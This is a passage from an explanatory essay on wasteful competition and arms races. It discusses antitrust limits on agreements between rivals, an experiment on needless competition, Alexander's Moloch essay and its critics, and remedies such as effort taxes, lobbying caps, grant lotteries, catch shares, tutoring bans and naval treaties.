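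- **University scholarships:** In 1991, the Justice Department sued MIT and the eight Ivy League universities for agreeing on how to award financial aid. A trial court found MIT liable, but an appeals court overturned the verdict, and the department later accepted most of the arrangement.

The universities said that without their agreement, they would have less aid to give to poorer students. Sabin treats the agreement as an attempt to control an arms race for the students with the best grades. But a larger scholarship is mostly a transfer from the university to the student, so the agreement saved few resources. It moved money from students with top grades to students with greater need, which may be fairer, but that is a separate argument from preventing waste. Sabin's suggestion that universities could limit spending on some facilities comes closer to doing that.

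Sabin thinks a court would probably accept a professional association's cap on its members' total advertising budgets, but warns that the arms-race argument is sometimes "a sham" to cover a cartel. Judges therefore tend to trust the argument more when it comes from people with no direct financial interest in the agreement. This precaution is sensible, but it excludes many of the rivals who waste the most, because they would save money by stopping.

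The penalties discourage honest agreements too. Companies could not get an advance ruling on most agreements with competitors, and a private lawsuit could cost them three times the damage. Suppose two firms would save 60 by limiting their advertisements, but a court might find that this had cost customers 40 and make the firms pay 120. The firms would expect to lose money on the agreement if they thought the chance of this was more than one in two. Sabin suggests that countries whose competition agencies can rule in advance could approve such agreements for a limited time and monitor prices.

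### Competing for something you could get for free

The obstacles described so far apply to people who would stop if they could trust the others. *Human competition is not lower if competing is socially wasteful* (Otten, 2022) tested whether people compete less when they don't need to. At Utrecht University, 204 people, nearly all students, played in groups of six for one, three or five rewards. Each could keep a sum of money or use it to enter the competition. Entrants had first claim on the rewards, with a random draw if there were more entrants than rewards.

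For 60 of the participants, any reward that no entrant claimed was lost, so some competition was useful. For the other 144, unclaimed rewards went at random to people who had stayed out, so a group would have earned the most if nobody had entered.

The two sets of participants entered at almost the same rate. The difference was about 3 percentage points and not statistically significant, and a further test confirmed that it was close to zero. When competing was wasteful, in three of the six versions of the game more than half of a group's members would have had to change their decision to reach the best outcome. When some competition was useful, the share who would have had to change was always less than half.

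The payoffs help explain why people entered. In one version, entering cost 20 and each reward was worth 80. With three rewards, entering paid better whatever the others did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If everyone entered, they earned an average of 40 each, compared with 60 if nobody did. With five rewards, the game became an assurance game, because entering paid better only if at least three others entered.

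In another version, entering cost 50 and a reward was worth only 60. When unclaimed rewards were free, entering had no higher expected payoff than staying out, whatever the others did, yet some people still entered. They may have enjoyed competing, as some subjects do in contests for a prize of zero, or they may not have worked out the odds. They are less likely to have misunderstood the rules, because nearly all of them had correctly answered a question about what happened to unclaimed rewards.

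Otten emphasizes people's expectations about whether others will compete. When people's estimate of the share of others who would enter was 1 percentage point higher, their own chance of entering was about half a point higher. When entering was expensive, people also overestimated how many others would enter. Otten concludes that lowering these expectations could reduce wasteful competition, perhaps more than removing the need to compete.

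Correcting rivals' expectations of each other should help most in assurance games, but a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma would still compete. The experiment measured expectations without changing them. People who want to compete may assume that others are like them, and correcting their expectations would then have less effect. The stakes were also small, since participants earned about 9 euros on average.

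### "Meditations on Moloch"

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the best-known popular essay on these problems, Alexander (2014) takes a much darker view, arguing that intense competition eventually makes people sacrifice everything that doesn't help them win. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", which uses the name of the ancient god Moloch for the forces that ruin people's lives. Ruby and Ravid, in a short reference entry titled *Moloch*, define the idea as a bad Nash equilibrium that nobody can escape alone.

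The argument starts with rivals competing for one thing, such as profit, votes or food. One of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. Those who do the same prosper, and those who refuse lose their place. Soon everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead, so they look for something else to give up. In one example, rats on a crowded island stop making art because any group that does finds less food and dies out.

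Another example is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. In clean water, each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm, itself included, $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm installed one, each would earn $700, but any farm could then raise its income to $999 by switching its filter off.

Farms on the lake can gain from restraint even if some of them refuse to join. Schelling's idea was to find the smallest group that gains from restraint, which here is 301 farms. If 301 farms install filters and the other 699 don't, each member of the group earns $1 and each free rider earns $301, so everyone is better off than before. With 600 members, each member would earn $300. The hard part is getting the first 301 to join together, since a smaller group wouldn't gain.

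Alexander recognizes four things that slow the process. People may have resources to spare. Physical limits restrict how much they can sacrifice, since exhausted workers produce less. Companies and politicians often compete by giving people what they want. Governments, guilds and social customs can coordinate people. But he argues that technology will weaken these protections.

One blog reply objects that Alexander's examples leave out ordinary decency. It argues that much of the problem disappears if people are 95 percent selfish instead of completely selfish, that most real dilemmas repeat, and that people, unlike rats or cancer cells, can see a trap and change the rules. It also cites evidence that countries haven't raced to weaken their pollution rules.

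A little kindness would not be enough to get filters installed in the lake, however. Suppose "95 percent selfish" means that a farmer values a dollar for somebody else at 5 cents. A filter costs the farmer $300 and brings the other 999 farms $999 in total, which the farmer values at about $50. The farmer would have to value other people's dollars at about 30 cents to install it without an agreement. Cooperation therefore has to come mostly from repetition and enforceable rules, which work best when the rivals are few and can see what the others do.

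The same reply gives a real case of rivals who stopped. In 1999 and early 2000, PayPal's staff worked up to 100 hours a week to beat a rival, X.com. Both companies feared that a financial crash would ruin them before either won, so they agreed to merge as equals in March 2000. This ended the waste, but only because they became one company. A merger between the main sellers in a market can raise prices just as a cartel does.

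The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different objection in *Perfect Competition*. He agrees that perfect competition over one thing would destroy everything else of value, but concludes that competition must be imperfect because plenty of value remains in the world. Perfect competition requires conditions such as identical products, full information, and free entry and exit, which real markets rarely come close to meeting.

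The contest models in earlier sections partly support Mowshowitz, because they predict full dissipation, which corresponds to giving up everything, only under certain conditions. But the value that remains today doesn't show that the process has stopped, since it may just be slow. Mowshowitz accepts that Alexander could be right about a distant future in which technology no longer changes and outside shocks no longer break up the worst systems.

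He also describes markets, such as ride-hailing and at times airlines, that are worse for sellers than perfect competition because firms can't easily leave. Firms accept losses now because they expect to profit after their rivals give up, but when too many expect this, most of them are wrong. This resembles the dollar auction, except that passengers get cheap fares while the competition lasts.

Mowshowitz adds that expecting perfect competition can help bring it about. In an assurance game, a firm that is certain its rivals will never hold back has no reason to hold back itself, and when the rivals see it spending, they become more certain that others won't hold back either.

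## Which remedies reduce the waste?

When rivals can't stop on their own, a government or funding body can change the terms on which they compete. It can make effort more expensive, limit it, narrow the gap between winning and losing, assign rights to the prize in advance, or ban the activity. Rival states have no government above them, so they have to agree on limits in a treaty.

### Taxing effort

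In the raffle for a prize of 100, two rivals put in 25 each. Suppose the government taxes effort at 100 percent, so that each unit costs 2 instead of 1. In Corchón's formula, doubling the unit cost halves the effort, so each rival puts in 12.5.

| Both rivals together | No tax | 100% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Real effort | 50 | 25 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 25 |
| Total outlay | 50 | 50 |

Each rival still pays out 25 and nets 25, but half of what it pays is now tax, which is a transfer. The rivals gain only if they get the revenue back. If each received a fixed payment of 12.5, each would net 37.5. If each instead received half of all the tax collected, part of a rival's own tax would come back to it, so a unit of effort would cost only 1.5 after the refund and each would put in 16.7.

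A tax can be more effective when each firm must choose between spending a fixed amount and spending nothing. In the 100-unit game, a firm spends 30 because it brings in 40. A tax of slightly more than a third on that spending raises its cost above 40, so neither firm spends, each keeps 50, and the government collects nothing.

The government can tax only what it can measure. It can check invoices for advertisements, but not how many evenings an executive spends with officials or how long a teenager studies. Suppose a unit of influence costs 1 through advertisements and 1.2 through executives' time. If the government taxes advertisements at 100 percent, the rivals switch to executives' time. Each buys 20.8 units at 1.2 for a total of 25, so the contest uses up 50, as it did before the tax. Any tax above 20 percent has the same result.

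Governments rarely tax contest effort itself, so the case for such a tax rests mainly on models. A tax can also discourage useful effort, just as Frank's consumption tax would discourage some useful purchases.

### Capping effort

A cap limits what each rival may spend, but it can increase total spending. Che and Gale show this in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, where they model lobbying as an all-pay auction in which one side values the prize more than the other.

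Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one lobbyist and 50 to the other. Without a cap, the stronger lobbyist can outbid the most the weaker one would pay, so the weaker one spends nothing half the time, which lets the stronger one spend less too. With a cap of 24, the stronger lobbyist can no longer outbid the weaker one. Both spend 24 and each has an even chance of winning. This is just worthwhile for the weaker lobbyist, because an even chance at 50 is worth 25.

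| | No cap | Cap of 24 | Cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total spending | 37.5 | 48 | 20 |
| Stronger lobbyist's chance of winning | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| What the two net together | 50 | 27 | 55 |

Any cap between 18.75 and 25 raises total spending in this example. A lower cap reduces spending, but the prize also goes more often to the lobbyist who values it less, so the two lobbyists together gain only if the cap is below 12.5. If both valued the prize at 100, even the cap of 24 would help, cutting their total spending from 100 to 48.

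A cap can also attract newcomers. A third lobbyist who values the prize at 48 would stay out without a cap. With a cap of 15, all three spend 15, for a total of 45.

Later models limit this result. A government usually sets a cap before it knows who will compete for what. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* (Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere, 2002) finds that in this case a lower cap always reduces expected spending, though it may still raise spending in a particular contest. *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying* drops the assumption that the politician cares only about who pays more. It finds that if the politician also prefers one side's policy, tightening a cap that already restricts the lobbyists always lowers expected contributions.

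#### Limits on campaign money

In the 1970s, the United States limited contributions to congressional candidates to $1,000 from an individual and $5,000 from a political action committee, which collects money for campaigns. Inflation-adjusted spending on congressional races then doubled between 1976 and 1992. Che and Gale say this increase fits their model but doesn't prove it, because much else changed in those years and donors could give "soft money" to the parties instead.

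The cap may achieve nothing if soft money is a less efficient way to win a politician's favour. Pastine and Pastine report that when the politician has no preference between policies, such a cap changes neither the policy outcome nor the lobbyists' costs. This is because, as with the tax on advertisements, lobbyists spend the same amount but buy less influence with it.

Limits on contributions can also increase the number of donors. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* finds that moderate limits on PAC contributions in American states increased the number of PACs, while very strict limits reduced it. But the number of PACs doesn't show how much they gave.

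A limit on candidates' spending is harder to get around by splitting donations than a limit on the donations themselves. The US Supreme Court struck down mandatory spending limits in 1976, but Brazil introduced them for mayoral elections in 2016. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022) found that in towns with stricter limits, more candidates ran, candidates were less wealthy, and incumbents were less likely to win again than in towns with looser limits. Education and health spending did not improve in the short run. The limits made elections more open, but the results don't show how much effort the limits saved, since each additional candidate also campaigns.

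Very strict limits on campaign spending could help incumbents, because a challenger whom few voters know needs to spend money to become known, while a sitting mayor doesn't.

### Changing the prize

Rivals also spend less when they have less to gain from winning. If the winner of the raffle gets 80 and the loser 20, the two rivals compete only for the difference of 60 and spend 30 in total instead of 50. Splitting the prize works poorly if anyone can enter, because a guaranteed 20 attracts people who have no chance of winning. It also reduces effort that the organizer wants, such as work on better designs in an architecture competition.

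Research funding is a good candidate for this remedy because funders want the research and have little use for the proposals. One survey of leading American universities found that academics spent 19 percent of their available research time writing grant proposals.

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, analyse partial lotteries, in which reviewers decide which proposals are good enough and winners are drawn at random from those. In their model, scientists with better ideas find it easier to write a strong proposal. If reviewers judge perfectly, every funded scientist writes to the same standard, which is just high enough to deter anyone with a weaker idea. When there is less money, the standard has to rise because it must deter scientists with better ideas, who are willing to work harder.

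The table applies Gross and Bergstrom's formulas to project ideas worth between 25 and 100, with good ideas rarer than poor ones. They assume that writing sharpens the idea enough to make up for a third of the effort, so the table counts only the other two thirds as lost.

| Per funded project | Value of the research | Research lost to writing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the best 45% | 66 | 38 | 28 |
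| Fund the best 15% | 81 | 63 | 18 |
| Fund 15%, drawn by lot from the best 45% | 66 | 38 | 28 |

The lottery reduces research value by 15 but saves 25 in proposal writing. Each scientist who qualifies has only a one-in-three chance of a grant, so nobody will put in more than a third of the work they would for a guaranteed one. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the net gain per funded project depends on the share of applicants who qualify for the lottery, not on how many of them get money.

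Winning a grant can also bring promotion or prestige. If that is worth another 25 to the scientist and only the best 15 percent of proposals get funding, the value of the research lost to proposal writing rises to 85. The funded research is worth only 81, so science would be better off without the competition.

Gross and Bergstrom did not fit their model to data, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't describe any real funder. Their paper does give two real cases where simpler paperwork failed to reduce effort. Australia's medical research council halved the length of an application in 2014, but researchers spent more time on proposals. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation moved to a two-stage process in 2012 without meaningfully reducing the total workload. Frankel and Kartik's model of admissions tests would lead us to expect these results.

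#### Trying out lotteries

New Zealand's Health Research Council became the first major funder to use a partial lottery in 2013. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that several larger bodies, including the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council, had considered the idea by early 2025 but had not adopted it. It also reports that lotteries could weaken public trust in how funders choose.

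A German foundation went further and held the lottery before peer review. In 2024, 6,033 people sent it a short project outline. It picked 500 of them at random, invited them to write full proposals, and funded 152 after review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that applying, reviewing and administering cost €4.2 million in total, or 8 percent of the money available. They estimate that a conventional competition, with full proposals and no lottery, would cost €13.1 million.

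The 68 percent saving relies on surveys in which applicants reported their own hours and guessed whether, without the lottery, they would have written a full proposal. Fewer than one in five replied. Even the short outlines took about 11 hours each, including colleagues' help. Based on average times, the outlines took around 65,000 hours in total, nearly twice as many as the full proposals.

The foundation funds new ways of teaching, so research grants may work differently. Luebber and colleagues could not read the proposals, so they can't say whether the funded projects were worse than those a conventional competition would have chosen. A lottery held before any review is as likely to reject the best ideas as the worst.

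#### Six applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, limited applications without changing its grants. It had found that AI tools allowed some scientists to submit more than 40 applications in one round. Since September 2025, it has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, with exceptions for training and conference grants (NIH, 2025). It also refuses applications that AI has substantially written.

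The cap has not stopped the number of applications from growing. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), more than 35,000 applications for a single round were under review in September 2026, with more to come. The previous record was 33,640. To cope, reviewers at most meetings will discuss 30 to 35 percent of applications instead of about half.

Without the cap, the number might have been even higher. But NIH expected the cap to affect relatively few people, so it could do little about a general rise. The cap also doesn't limit how much work goes into each application. AI tools have the opposite effect to the tax on effort. If they halve the cost of a unit of effort, rivals in the raffle put in twice as much effort and spend the same as before.

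### Assigning rights in advance

Governments often protect fish stocks by limiting the total catch and closing the season when boats reach the limit. But this starts a race, because a boat that fishes slowly leaves more for the others. Owners buy bigger boats and engines, and crews go out in storms. Because the whole catch reaches the market at once, much of it ends up frozen or canned. By the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut season had shrunk to two or three days a year.

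Catch shares divide the total allowed catch among boat owners before the season starts. An owner with the right to 10 percent of the catch doesn't get any more fish by buying a larger engine, and can wait for good weather or a better price. Owners can usually sell their shares too, so the fishing can move to whoever does it most cheaply. After Alaska introduced individual halibut quotas in 1995, the season lasted about eight months.

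One fishery could be a special case, so Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, matched American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar ones that didn't. In *Slowing the race to fish*, they report strong evidence from 39 fisheries that catch shares spread the catch over a longer season on average. *Sharing the catch means more for everyone*, a blog post by EDF, an environmental group that supports catch shares, cites a US fisheries service study that also found longer seasons.

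In some fisheries the season stayed the same length, because other rules had already extended it. The season became shorter in a few, mostly those for cheaper species that boats catch alongside more valuable ones. Crews seem to have caught the cheaper fish quickly to leave time to fish carefully for the others.

A longer season is only an indirect measure of waste, because it doesn't show how much owners saved on boats and fuel. Some of the savings come from small operators selling out. Birkenbach and colleagues acknowledge concerns about what happens to fishing communities when a few people hold the rights. A newcomer has to buy a share from somebody who may have received it for free.

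The first allocation of shares can itself start a race. If owners expect the government to base shares on past catches, they have a reason to fish harder beforehand, much as Indian manufacturers built idle factories to qualify for import licences. The government could avoid this by auctioning the shares, which would turn their value into public revenue, but existing owners would oppose an auction.

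### Banning the activity

In July 2021, China required companies that tutored children in school subjects during the nine years of compulsory education to become non-profit organizations. It also banned them from teaching these subjects at weekends or in school holidays. The government wanted to reduce children's workload and the cost of raising them.

After the ban, the number of tutoring centres fell from about 124,000 to fewer than 10,000 by early 2022, according to the education ministry. But the entrance exams for senior high school and university remained, so families still had a reason to seek an advantage. Within weeks of the ban, the ministry was warning about tutors who worked as "live-in teachers" or high-end domestic staff. In 2023, it introduced fines of up to 100,000 yuan for disguised lessons, which suggests the lessons had continued.

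Families' current spending is hard to establish because those who pay for illegal lessons have good reason not to report them. Spending on registered classes must have fallen sharply, but Chinese and foreign newspapers described parents who paid much more than before for private lessons at home.

Even if a ban on tutoring greatly reduced the number of pupils, it might not reduce the total teaching time. Suppose every child used to spend an hour a week in a tutoring class of ten, which takes a tenth of an hour of a teacher's time per child. After the ban, 80 percent of families stop tutoring and 20 percent hire a private tutor for an hour a week. Averaged over all the children, that takes a fifth of an hour per child, twice as much as before.

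A ban also changes who can compete. Classes and online courses are cheap per pupil but easy for inspectors to find, while a private tutor in a family's home is expensive and hard to detect. The families most likely to stop are therefore those who can't afford a private tutor. If the lessons teach something useful, their children lose that learning as well as the chance to compete.

South Korea's military government imposed an even broader ban in 1980. It gradually relaxed the rules, and the Constitutional Court overturned what was left in 2000. South Korean children now get far more tutoring than children in most countries. The later curfews on cram schools mainly reduced spending by rich families, so a narrower rule may increase inequality less than a ban would, but it also leaves more of the competition in place.

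### Limiting battleships by treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning expensive new battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries scrap 66 large warships, including many still under construction. The treaty they signed with France and Italy in February 1922 stopped most new battleship building for ten years. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, and Japan 315,000.

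The 5:5:3 ratio came close to cutting every country's effort in the same proportion. Hughes based it on the fleets' existing strength, so each country could scrap ships without falling far behind. Cheating is also easy to detect, because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide.

The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit how many a country could build. The navies soon began building cruisers of almost exactly that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to stop them. In 1930, the London Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of cruisers, with separate limits for those with larger and smaller guns. Japan then built the *Mogami* class, which counted as light cruisers but had enough small guns to be powerful. It replaced these guns with eight-inch ones after the treaties ended.

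The Washington treaty probably saved money in the 1920s even though navies went on competing in cruisers, because a 10,000-ton cruiser cost far less than a 35,000-ton battleship. Some of the saving might have happened anyway, since governments were short of money after the war. The treaty's ratio of battleship tonnage also kept Japan in third place, which many of its naval officers resented. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later.

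### Where the effort goes instead

Caps, bans and treaties usually restrict one way of competing and leave the prize in place, so rivals look for another. Sellers under China's price-war rules, for example, may turn to rebates. If the substitute is more expensive but just as decisive, like executives' time in the tax example, rivals use up as much as before. If it is also less decisive, they use up less. In Tullock's formula, two rivals who switch from effort with an r of 1 to effort with an r of 0.5 spend 25 in total instead of 50. Cruisers were probably less decisive than battleships, but a private tutor may be more decisive than a crowded class.

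Catch shares are less vulnerable to this problem because they remove the reward for extra effort of any kind. Batch auctions do much the same for speed in financial markets. But rivals can instead compete over who gets the rights. Partial lotteries for research funding still leave scientists competing to qualify.

Established rivals often gain from limits on competition, since they tend to help write the rules. Catch shares favour the boats already fishing, and the Washington ratio favoured the two largest navies. Companies that agreed on similar limits among themselves could face an antitrust case because the limits would favour them over newcomers. A government can protect newcomers by making rights expire, but if it then awards new ones for past effort, rivals will again compete to qualify for them.

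Of the remedies' drawbacks, the loss of useful effort varies most from case to case. Racing adds nothing to a fixed catch of fish, so slowing the boats sacrifices little useful effort. But campaign spending helps voters learn about unfamiliar candidates, and tutoring may teach children mathematics. In those cases, a remedy that halves the effort could leave people worse off.
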